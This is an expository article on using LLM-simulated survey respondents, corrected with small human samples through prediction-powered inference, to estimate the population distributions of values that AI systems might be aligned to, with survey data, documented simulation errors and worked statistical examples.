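# Correcting simulated survey respondents with small human samples to estimate the values AI is aligned to

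## What is estimated, and what a simulated respondent is

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Much of it concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Because people hold different values, some researchers aim at the spread of values in a population, meaning the share of people who hold each view on a contested question. A description of human values becomes an alignment target when developers train an AI system towards it or audit the system against it.

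Getting such a description requires finding out what people think, and good surveys are slow and expensive. Language models can substitute for them cheaply. Given details about a person, a model can answer a survey question as that person might, and it can do this ten thousand times in an afternoon. The answers are sometimes close to what people say and sometimes far off. It is an open question in both statistics and AI whether a small number of real answers can correct a large number of simulated ones well enough for the result to serve as a target.

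### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers commonly align language models by training them to give answers that human raters prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. They define three ways a model could respect disagreement instead. An Overton pluralistic model lays out all the reasonable answers to a question (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions a public finds acceptable at a given time). A steerable pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does.

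Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with an invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism requires the model to present the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving things alone. Under steerable pluralism, a model with the instruction to put people of limited mobility first should argue coherently from that priority. Distributional pluralism is about frequencies: if 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers over many runs should fall in the same proportions. In symbols, the aim is

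P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give it.

Only the distributional aim always requires accurate population shares. For an Overton model, it is enough to know that a sizeable part of the public supports a view, whether that part is 20% or 35%. Steering towards a role or a principle requires no shares, though steering towards a demographic group may require them. P_H always comes from a sample and includes that sample's errors.

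Two collections of survey data serve as the usual reference. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) presents OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the polling organisation Pew Research Center had asked its US panel, with separate answer shares for 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions compiled at the AI company Anthropic. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running project that asks national samples around the world the same questions about beliefs and values.

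Early comparisons with these data showed large gaps. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, and it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83% of Russians in the survey chose that answer. Sorensen and colleagues compared raw models with their preference-trained versions, and in almost every pair the trained version was further from the human distribution. Those models are now several generations old, but the result is a large part of why distributional pluralism became a research aim.

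Researchers have since begun training models towards survey values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned the answers of 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries into roughly 500,000 training examples. This works for questions that a survey has already covered. But the survey round behind their data took from 2017 to 2022, and no survey covers most of what users ask a chatbot, which makes simulation tempting.

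### Fixing the estimand

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate the estimand. "What Americans think about abortion" is too vague to be one. A real survey item shows how much has to be settled first. In the 25-country survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), interviewers asked whether having an abortion is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. These are the percentages for three countries from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026):

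| Country | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 47 | 31 | 3,605 |
| Sweden | 74 | 5 | 18 | 1,001 |
| Nigeria | 3 | 86 | 9 | 1,037 |

An estimand must first specify a population. The US figure of 47% covers all adults, but the figure is 59% among Christians and 23% among people with no religion. These are three different estimands from the same survey, and matching one is weak evidence of matching the others. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups matches the overall 50% exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

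The estimate also depends on which question the survey asks. ABC News, in *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (2026), reported a Pew finding that 60% of Americans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. That figure and the 47% who call abortion morally wrong add up to more than 100%, so unless opinion shifted between the two surveys, some Americans think abortion is wrong but want it to be legal. A developer has to decide which of the two attitudes the model should reflect. Small differences in wording matter too. Pew's US version uses "morally wrong" where the version for other countries uses "morally unacceptable", and it did not record the spontaneous reply that it depends on the situation, which 26% of Israelis gave. Some survey questions don't concern the relevant kind of values. Agarwal and colleagues dropped 18 of 59 groups of questions because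 they asked about perceptions of the world (are elections fair?) or personal habits, neither of which indicates what an AI system should recommend.

The answer scale matters as much as the wording. The World Values Survey also includes a question about abortion, but respondents answer on a scale from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of survey files, shows that 11.2% of Australian respondents chose 1 and 16.6% chose 5. On Pew's three-option question, 46% of respondents in Australia chose acceptable, 18% unacceptable and 35% not a moral issue. Neither set of figures can be converted into the other, because the ten-point scale has no option for people who think abortion is not a moral issue.

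Last, the estimand may be an average or the whole distribution. On the same scale for euthanasia, the 2017 US file in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) has 17.3% of respondents at 1, 17.5% at 5 and 10.8% at 10, with a mean of about 5.4. (These figures are unweighted, so they describe the sample rather than the population.) A country in which everybody answered 5 or 6 could have the same mean with far less disagreement. For an item with two answers, the share choosing one gives the whole distribution. IHSN lists 39.6% of the US respondents as saying that most people can be trusted, and all but a handful of the rest gave the other answer.

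### How a model answers for somebody

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to give the answer that a person with certain characteristics would give. These characteristics make up a profile, which typically includes age, sex, education and region, and perhaps religion and party. A profile file is a large set of such profiles without answers, for instance from census records. A program turns each profile into a few sentences and adds the survey question with its options. Santurkar and colleagues tried three wordings, presenting group membership as the reply to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group.

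Researchers then have to convert the model's output into one of the permitted answers, and their methods vary considerably. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods from three families. The first uses the probability that the model assigns to each option as the first word of its response. The second restricts the output to valid options or asks the model to state a percentage for every option. The third lets the model write freely, then has it classify its own text as one of the options.

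The researcher estimates population shares by averaging the model's probabilities across profiles. Suppose that for the Pew abortion item a model gives one profile the probabilities 10% acceptable, 70% wrong and 20% not a moral issue, and gives another profile 50%, 20% and 30%. The average is 30%, 45% and 25%. If the researcher keeps only the likeliest answer for each profile, the first counts as "wrong" and the second as "acceptable". The shares are then 50%, 50% and 0%, so the simulated population no longer includes anyone who sees no moral issue.

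Ahnert and colleagues tested how much the method of getting answers from a model matters by generating 32 million simulated answers with ten openly available models, on four surveys of political attitudes in the US and Germany. They scored how well the answers matched individual respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. On the German surveys, scores differed by more than 0.35 even among set-ups that beat a random reshuffling of the human answers. Restricting the output to a single valid option matched individuals best, while having the model state a percentage for every option was best for estimating shares within groups. They also reversed the order of the options and replaced the answer texts with letters, to test whether the simulated answers stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.74 with restricted output and 0.27 when the researchers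 read off next-word probabilities. Newer and larger models may well be more consistent, but a simulated share still depends on the model, prompt and method, so a correction worked out for one combination may not suit another.

### Ten thousand answers and a wrong number

Suppose that Pew's figure of 47% is the true share of US adults who consider abortion morally wrong, and that a model answering for 10,000 profiles answers "morally wrong" for 57% of them (an invented figure). This estimate has a bias of 10 percentage points, which is the error that remains however many answers one collects. Its variance measures how much it would move if one repeated the exercise with new profiles, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. For a share p from n independent answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.57 × 0.43/10,000), or about half a percentage point.

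A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 56% to 58%. Over repeated samples, 95% of such intervals should contain the true value. Here the true value is twenty standard errors from the estimate, so intervals from repeated simulations would practically never contain it. Generating a million answers would make the problem worse, because the interval would narrow further around 57%.

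A random sample of 100 people has a standard error of 5 points and an interval about 20 points wide. That interval is much wider than the simulation's, but it contains the true value about 95% of the time. The typical total error, √(bias² + variance), is 5 points for the 100 people and 10 points for the 10,000 simulated answers, so a random sample of about 25 people would have been as accurate as the simulation. If the bias had been 2 points instead of 10, the simulation would have been as accurate as a random sample of nearly 600 people. Researchers cannot tell from the simulated answers alone which of these two cases they are in, so almost everyone in this field wants at least some human answers.

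Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give a procedure for limiting how many simulated answers are used. In their example, the true share is 40% and the simulated share is 60%. With six simulated answers or fewer, the interval is too wide to be useful, and with about 18 or more it is so narrow that it misses the true share. To choose the number, they take older questions with known human results, build a somewhat widened interval from the first k simulated answers to each, and raise k as long as the intervals miss the human result on at most 2.5% of the questions. They allow half the usual 5% because the human results are themselves samples. The final k is their measure of how many people the model is worth, and it holds for a new question only if that question resembles the old ones.

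Pollsters used effective sample sizes before language models existed. Pew interviewed 183 Jewish Americans for a related question and reports an effective sample size of 66, with a margin of error of 12.1 points. Such a loss usually occurs because pollsters weight some respondents more than others to make the sample resemble the population. Researchers hope that simulated answers will increase the effective sample size. If 100 people plus a simulation give the same precision as 130 people alone, the effective sample size gain is 30%. This gain is meaningful only if the confidence interval contains the true value as often as stated.

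### Four views, and a dispute about the target

The human sample is the small set of people who answer for themselves and for whom the researcher also generates a simulated answer. Views differ on how to use it.

Some researchers would use simulated answers as they are, once tests on past surveys have shown that the errors are tolerable. Others favour prediction-powered inference (PPI), which averages the simulated answers over the profile file and corrects the result by the simulated answers' average error in the human sample. Others treat a simulated answer like the result of an imperfect medical test and use the test's error rates to estimate the true share from the simulated one. Sceptics would spend the whole budget on people and use only the human answers. There is also a separate dispute over whether an AI system ought to match a survey distribution at all, however accurate it is.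 Santurkar and colleagues, who built one of the two standard data sets, warned against optimising for it indiscriminately.

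## The case for simulated respondents without correction

People trust a new poll because earlier polls by the same method came close to election results. Researchers who use simulated answers without correction reason similarly. They ask a model questions with known human results and compare its answers with the human ones. If the match is good, they use the model alone where no human results exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this reasoning "validate-then-simulate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Some researchers apply it only to small variations on a tested scenario. Others go much further. Binz and colleagues say that Centaur, a language model with extra training on psychology experiments, can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

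Simulated respondents can be useful without correction even if they are imperfect. A simulated share with a bias of 4 percentage points is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 150 people. For small groups, a simulation can be less accurate than this and still improve on a survey. Pew's margin of error for Jewish Americans was 12.1 points, so a simulation with a typical error of 5 points would be an improvement.

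### The validation record

Much of the interest goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a model from 2020. For respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, they turned each person's characteristics into a short first-person description and had the model complete it with a presidential vote. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 2012, the simulated respondents had an average probability of 39.1% of voting for Mitt Romney, compared with 40.4% in the real survey. However, the descriptions included party and ideology. A voter's party usually predicts their vote, but few questions about values have such a strong predictor.

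Park and colleagues (2024) gave their model far more information. They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build agents that answered questions from the General Social Survey, a national survey of American attitudes. Because people are not fully consistent, the participants answered again two weeks later to provide a benchmark. The agents reached 85% of the participants' own consistency, according to the summary in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*. If a participant repeats 80% of her answers, a score of 85% means that her agent matched 68% of her answers. This score measures accuracy for individuals, which doesn't determine accuracy for population shares. If 32% of the answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong, the errors may cancel out completely, or they may all go one way and shift the share by 32 points.

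Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message about vaccines, for example, and others don't, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample under each condition and calculated the same differences. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85.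 The correlation remained high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results.

This result is impressive, but accurate predictions of effects don't imply accurate estimates of population shares. An effect is a difference, so any bias common to both conditions cancels out. Suppose a message raises real support for a policy from 45% to 50%, and simulated support from 60% to 65%. The predicted effect is exactly right, but both simulated shares are 15 points too high. Correlation also doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size, and GPT-4 systematically overestimated them. On a second collection of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many interventions), the correlations were lower, though similar to those of expert forecasters.

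GPT-4 has also predicted average answers to new questions. TechRadar reported in *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* that the model wrote personality questions and predicted the overall pattern of answers before any of the 600 participants had replied. Although personality differs somewhat from contested values, the model could not have seen the answers beforehand.

### What it offers to alignment

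Simulated respondents cost far less than human ones. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, estimate that their cheaper method cost half a cent per simulated respondent for answers to 27 questions. At that rate, asking 2,000 questions in 100 countries, with 1,000 simulated respondents in each, would cost less than $40,000, roughly the price of one such human survey.

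Simulated respondents also don't get tired, so questionnaires can be as long as the researcher likes. Hullman and colleagues note that some scholars hope to use them to study elites, small minorities and even people in the past. For alignment, the main attraction is probably that researchers can ask them questions that users ask chatbots but no survey has covered, such as whether to report a colleague or how to divide an inheritance.

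Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a more ambitious suggestion in his 2023 essay *A proposal for importing society's values*. Small groups of ordinary people would deliberate on value questions, and a language model would learn from records of their discussions how to simulate a deliberation on any new question. The simulations would estimate what people would conclude after discussion, which an ordinary survey doesn't measure. For this to work, the real groups would have to be representative, and the simulated groups would have to reach the conclusions that real groups would reach on questions none of them has discussed. Developers could check the simulations against deliberations kept out of the training data. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 overestimated the effects of messages. If models also overestimate the effects of deliberation, which is itself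 a kind of experimental treatment, simulated citizens will change their minds too readily.

### Recorded errors

The best-known critique is *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), in which Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate social and political groups in place of ANES respondents, using feeling thermometers that run from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ma and colleagues quote the paper's finding that every simulated mean was within one standard deviation of the human mean. That is a loose standard, since a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical respondent is from the average. The simulated answers also varied less than the human ones, and analyses of how ratings depend on demographics would often have led to different conclusions from those based on human answers. Small changes to the prompt, or running the same prompt three months later, changed the distribution of answers.

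ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, but studies of newer models report similar problems. Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, to simulate the 2,012 people in Singapore's World Values Survey sample. Each prompt contained 14 characteristics, and the researchers generated 30 sets of answers per person. These are some of the results on the survey's ten-point scale, where 1 means "never justifiable", with all questions in a single prompt:

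| Item | Human mean | Simulated mean | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 3.22 | 3.41 | 2.70 | 0.89 |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.10 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 4.20 | 2.99 | 1.96 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.24 | 2.86 | 1.18 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

The simulated means for abortion and euthanasia would pass most validation tests. But the simulated answers have only a third of the human spread, so a developer who used them as a target would greatly underestimate how much Singaporeans disagree. On benefits fraud, every simulated respondent answered 1. Across all 27 items, the simulated means were off by 0.37 standard deviations on average, and the simulated answers had 23% of the human spread.

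Answers that vary too little can also mislead researchers about experiments. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies. Depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among humans. Low variation is a likely reason, because smaller differences reach statistical significance when answers vary less.

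Models make simulated people too similar and also exaggerate the differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew study, found exaggerated group differences, as did a test on musical taste by Ma and colleagues. Stereotyping explains how the two errors can occur together. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If the model gives everybody the typical answer of their group, simulated support is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. This removes all disagreement within the groups and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 100. If the groups are equally large, overall support is still 50%, so checking the national figure would not reveal the problem.

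The errors are also larger for some groups than for others. The same Pew study, Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), used "digital twins" (simulated respondents built to mirror particular people). It found poor estimates of public opinion overall and especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. An earlier test by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), found errors of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model, for approval of Donald Trump and voting intention. The average error for core demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump reached 15. A random sample of only about 25 people per group would have an average error of 8 points on a question that divides a group evenly. The simulation was worth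 somewhat more than such a sample, because some of the measured error is noise in the human survey. Verasight sells access to human respondents and has an interest in such results, but Pew's findings point the same way.

Models tend to be least accurate for hard-to-reach groups, which weakens the argument that even a mediocre simulation of these groups could help because human samples of them are small. Lam and colleagues cite a study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a summary of work by Peng and colleagues, reports that digital twins tended to be more accurate for people with high education and income.

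Results also still depend on how the prompt is written. Using the same model and profiles, Lam and colleagues compared a single prompt containing all the questions with a series of prompts that each held one question or a small block. The mean for homosexuality was 4.20 with the single prompt and 5.05 with the separate ones, against a human mean of 3.38. Without the human figure, a researcher would have had no particular reason to prefer either.

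### Better prompts, value-based personas and stronger models

Defenders of simulation accept most of these findings and regard them as technical problems. Jacy Anthis, a researcher quoted in Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*, considers the challenges solvable, although he thinks fixing poor generalisation to new settings may require a theory of language models that nobody has yet. In the same article, Nicole Meister describes prompts that produce more human-like variation, such as asking a model to simulate 30 people at once. Showing the model how a group answered related questions worked even better. For instance, a model shown Democrats' and Republicans' views on religion and drunk driving can better estimate their views on the morality of drinking.

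More information in the prompt doesn't always improve accuracy. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested whether accuracy would rise, as expected, with each addition of country data. It did for Claude and Llama models, but GPT and Gemini became less accurate at one step because they gave too much weight to people's own willingness to contribute to climate action.

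Training on human answers is another option. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for unseen studies matched human distributions 36% better. That is a real gain, but because it is relative, a developer can't use it to work out how large the remaining error is on a given question.

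Value-based personas are perhaps the most promising idea for alignment. Age and education are only indirect clues to what people value, so Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, described people by their values instead. They sampled respondents from the World Values Survey and turned each respondent's answers on topics such as religion, authority and family into sentences. The model then answered other survey questions as each persona, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They tested this in ten countries with several families of recent models. In most combinations of model and country, value-based personas produced lower errors than demographic profiles or the country's name alone. The improvement was largest for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana.

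The answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a second step. If p_k is the model's probability for option k and r_k is the option's position on the scale, the adjusted probability is

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β r_k).

A value of T above 1 flattens the distribution, which usually pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers choose β to restore the original average. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64% to the scores 0, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.6. Setting T = 2 changes these to 13%, 36% and 51% and lowers the average to 1.38. Restoring the average gives 6%, 28% and 66%, which is slightly more spread out than the original. The researchers set T from the human answers to other questions, and the adjusted distributions came much closer to the human ones.

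By design, this step does not correct any error in the average. It also can't add spread when all of a model's answers are at one end of the scale. If the simulated average for benefits fraud is 1 on a scale that starts at 1, every answer must be 1. A larger limitation is that the method builds its personas from the target population's own survey answers. It can usefully extend an existing values survey to new questions, but it still needs human data and offers little for populations that no survey has reached.

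Less evidence supports the hope that stronger models will solve the problem by themselves. In 2025, Verasight found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did worse at simulating survey answers than the older and much smaller GPT-4o-mini. Abels and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better with demographic or value-based personas, but size made no clear difference when the prompt gave only a country. Newer models are also harder to validate. Luke Hewitt, one of Ashokkumar's co-authors, points out in the Stanford article that they have more of the published studies in their training data and that some can search the web. A good score may therefore mean that the model had already seen the answer or looked it up.

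Elections avoid this problem because nobody knows the result beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. Simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls missed it by 6.4. An error in the margin is about twice the error in each party's share, so the simulations were only about one point worse per party. This is a respectable result, but elections are among the most heavily polled subjects.

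In its fourth study of simulated respondents, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight tried to build the best system it could. The system's errors were about 2 points on questions that pollsters ask often and up to 12.8 points on newer ones, and neither newer models nor combinations of models helped. An error of 2 points would justify using the simulation as it is. But researchers can validate a model only on questions that people have already answered, and these are disproportionately the familiar ones, so validation tends to make the model look more accurate than it is on the questions for which a developer needs it. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that such tests can't rule out systematic bias, and the formal conditions for uncorrected use are strict. Hewitt himself would gladly simulate an experiment before running it, to help choose the wording or the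 conditions. For most other uses, he doesn't think researchers can yet tell whether a new case is similar enough to the ones they have tested.

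## The case for prediction-powered correction with a random human sample

Supporters of prediction-powered inference (PPI) use a small random human sample to measure the model's error on a new question and correct for it. They therefore don't have to judge whether the question resembles the ones on which the model did well. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and proved that in large samples its confidence intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, however bad the predictions are. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, reject simulated answers as a replacement for surveys but think discarding those answers wastes information.

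### The estimator

Take a yes-or-no question and count yes as 1 and no as 0, so that an average is the share who say yes. The human sample has n people and the profile file has N profiles. For each person, Y is the human answer and f is the simulated one. The calculation uses three averages:

- H, the average human answer in the human sample
- S_n, the average simulated answer for the same n people
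- S_N, the average simulated answer over the profile file

The average error in the human sample is H − S_n, and the PPI estimate adds it to the simulated average over the file:

θ = S_N + (H − S_n).

The model's bias cancels because the corrected estimate adds S_N and subtracts S_n, and both estimate the share of the population for whom the model answers yes. The invented model from the first section puts the share of Americans who call abortion morally wrong at 57% when the truth is 47%. Over many random samples, H averages 47% and S_n averages 57%, so the correction averages −10 points. S_N also averages 57%, so the corrected estimate averages 57 − 10 = 47%. A bias of 2 points or 40 would cancel in the same way.

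This holds on average over repeated samples. In any single sample the measured error will be somewhat off, a point that Hullman and colleagues find researchers don't always recognise. The variance determines how far off it tends to be. If the human sample and the profile file are independent,

Var(θ) = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N,

while the variance of the human answers alone is Var(Y)/n. With thousands of profiles, Var(f)/N is close to zero. PPI is then more precise than the human answers alone if the model's errors vary less from person to person than the answers do.

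The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how much the model's errors vary, not on their average size. If a survey asks how many hours people volunteer each month and a model is three hours too high for everybody, its errors don't vary, so a handful of people would be enough to correct it perfectly. A model that predicts the true population average for everybody has no bias, but its errors vary as much as the answers do, so it makes the estimate no more precise than the human sample alone.

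### The tuning weight

The correction can also make an estimate worse, because subtracting a simulated answer that has little to do with the human one adds noise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a large profile file, PPI is less precise than the human answers alone if Var(f), the variance of the simulated answers, is greater than 2 Cov(Y, f). The covariance, Cov(Y, f), measures how strongly human and simulated answers move together.

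Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem with a tuning weight λ:

θ_λ = H + λ(S_N − S_n).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimator, and λ = 0 gives the human answers alone. The extra precision comes from the second term, which corrects for chance imbalances in the human sample. If S_n is higher than S_N, the sample happens to contain too many people for whom the model answers yes. H is then probably a little too high, and the second term lowers the estimate. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Its average over repeated samples is zero, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

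The best λ is the one with the smallest variance. The variance is

Var(θ_λ) = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)]/n + λ² Var(f)/N,

and setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f)(1 + n/N)].

With this weight, the variance is Var(Y)/n multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated answers. If the profile file is much larger than the human sample, the multiplier is about 1 − ρ², and the estimate is as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) people. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore equivalent to having 10% more respondents, 0.5 to having 33% more, and 0.7 to having 96% more. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the equivalent result that the number of people required for a given precision falls by about ρ² × 100%, which is a quarter when the correlation is 0.5.

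Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested the tuned estimator on artificial data, making the predictions by adding random noise to the true outcomes. With little noise, it did about as well as λ = 1, and with a lot of noise, about as well as the human data alone. With moderate noise, it was clearly better than both. This last result follows from the formulas. When the noise has the same variance as the outcomes, Var(Y − f) equals Var(Y), so λ = 1 is no better than the human data alone, but the best λ is about one half and cuts the variance in half.

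Tuning λ also helps when simulated answers are too similar to one another. For a large profile file, the best λ is about ρ times the ratio of the human standard deviation to the simulated one. In the Singapore study, the human standard deviation on abortion was about three times the simulated one. If ρ were 0.4, the best λ would be about 1.2, which stretches the simulated differences. Some versions of the method restrict λ to between 0 and 1, but this isn't necessary for an average. Tuning can't help with an item such as benefits fraud, where every simulated respondent gave the same answer, because S_N and S_n are then always equal.

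### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A random sample of 200 people answers a yes-or-no question, and a model answers it for the same people:

| | Simulated yes | Simulated no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human yes | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Human no | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The share of humans who answer yes, H, is 110/200 = 55%. The model's simulated share for the same people, S_n, is 140/200 = 70%, and its simulated share for a file of 10,000 people's profiles, S_N, is 68%.

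With λ = 1, the estimate is 68 + (55 − 70) = 53%. The error Y − f is −1 for 50 people, +1 for 20 people and 0 for the other 130. Its variance is 0.3275, more than the variance of the human answers, 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The standard error is √(0.3275/200 + 0.2176/10,000), or 4.1 percentage points. The human answers alone have a standard error of 3.5 points, so the untuned correction makes the estimate less precise.

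For the tuned version, the covariance is the share of people whose human and simulated answers are both yes minus the product of the two yes shares, or 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.065. The variance of the simulated answers is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and n/N is 0.02, so λ is 0.065/(0.21 × 1.02), or about 0.30. The estimate is 55 + 0.30 × (68 − 70) = 54.4%, with a standard error of 3.4 points.

| Estimate | λ | Share yes (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) |
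|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers alone | – | 68.0 | 0.5 | 67.1 to 68.9 |
| Human answers alone | 0 | 55.0 | 3.5 | 48.1 to 61.9 |
| PPI | 1 | 53.0 | 4.1 | 45.0 to 61.0 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.30 | 54.4 | 3.4 | 47.8 to 61.0 |

The correlation between human and simulated answers is about 0.29, and the 10,000 simulated answers are worth about 17 extra people. The gain is small because the model gives the right answer for only 65% of the people, when answering yes for everybody would be right for 55%. The model's bias of roughly 15 points doesn't limit the gain, since PPI removes bias without losing precision. Using a million profiles instead of 10,000 would add the equivalent of less than half a person.

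More accurate simulated answers would help a lot. If the model had been wrong about only 10 of the 110 people who said yes and 15 of the 90 who said no, the correlation would have been about 0.75, and the same profile file would have improved the estimate as much as surveying about 240 more people. Researchers can also make the estimate slightly more precise with the same model by using its probability of a yes instead of one randomly drawn answer, because the draw adds noise unrelated to the person.

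The profiles limit the gain, however good the model is. A simulated answer depends only on the profile, so it can't capture differences between people whose profiles are identical. If the characteristics in a profile account for 15% of the variation in the answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.15 and the gain can't exceed about 18%. Tuned PPI reaches this limit if the simulated answers rise and fall in proportion to the average human answer for each profile.

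The possible gains are much larger in some other fields. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms from a computer vision model's predictions and a random set of human labels. They needed 189 labelled images to show that the share is above 20%, compared with 449 without the predictions. But the vision model's predictions were based on a picture of each galaxy, while a simulated respondent's answers are based on only a few facts about a person. The gains from simulated respondents that Hullman and colleagues cite are all below 15%.

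### Assumptions

PPI requires no assumption about how good the model is, but it does require several about how researchers collect and process the data:

- The human sample is random. Surveys rarely give everybody the same chance of selection, but if the chances are known, researchers can use weighted averages in the formula, as Wei and Zhu do. Whether people take part must also not depend on their answers. If supporters of a policy are more willing to respond, H is too high, and the corrected estimate is too high as well. In a test with housing prices, Song and colleagues found that when the missing prices were missing for reasons connected with the prices themselves, every variant of PPI was biased, and so was the estimate from the observed prices alone.
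- The human sample and the profile file represent the same population. Suppose that in the worked example the file had left out some groups, and that its simulated share was 60% instead of 68%. The estimate would have moved by 8 points with λ = 1 and by 2.4 points with λ = 0.30. The characteristics must also mean the same thing in both places. Wei and Zhu, whose profile file was a large US census survey, had to recode education, income and occupation into common categories and could use only characteristics that both surveys recorded.
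- The simulated answers for both come from the same model, prompt and settings. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) accordingly defines f as the prediction under one chosen prompt and one way of getting answers from the model. In the Singapore study, splitting up the prompt moved the simulated average for homosexuality by 0.85 points. If a researcher used one version for the human sample and the other for the file, that difference, times λ, would end up in the estimate. The same thing could happen if a company updated its model between the two runs.
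- Nobody has fitted the model to the human sample, whether by training it on these people's answers or by choosing the prompt that matched them best.
- The human sample is large enough for the normal approximation behind the confidence interval, and for a reliable estimate of λ. In very small samples, tuned PPI can be less precise than the human answers alone unless the correlation is high enough.

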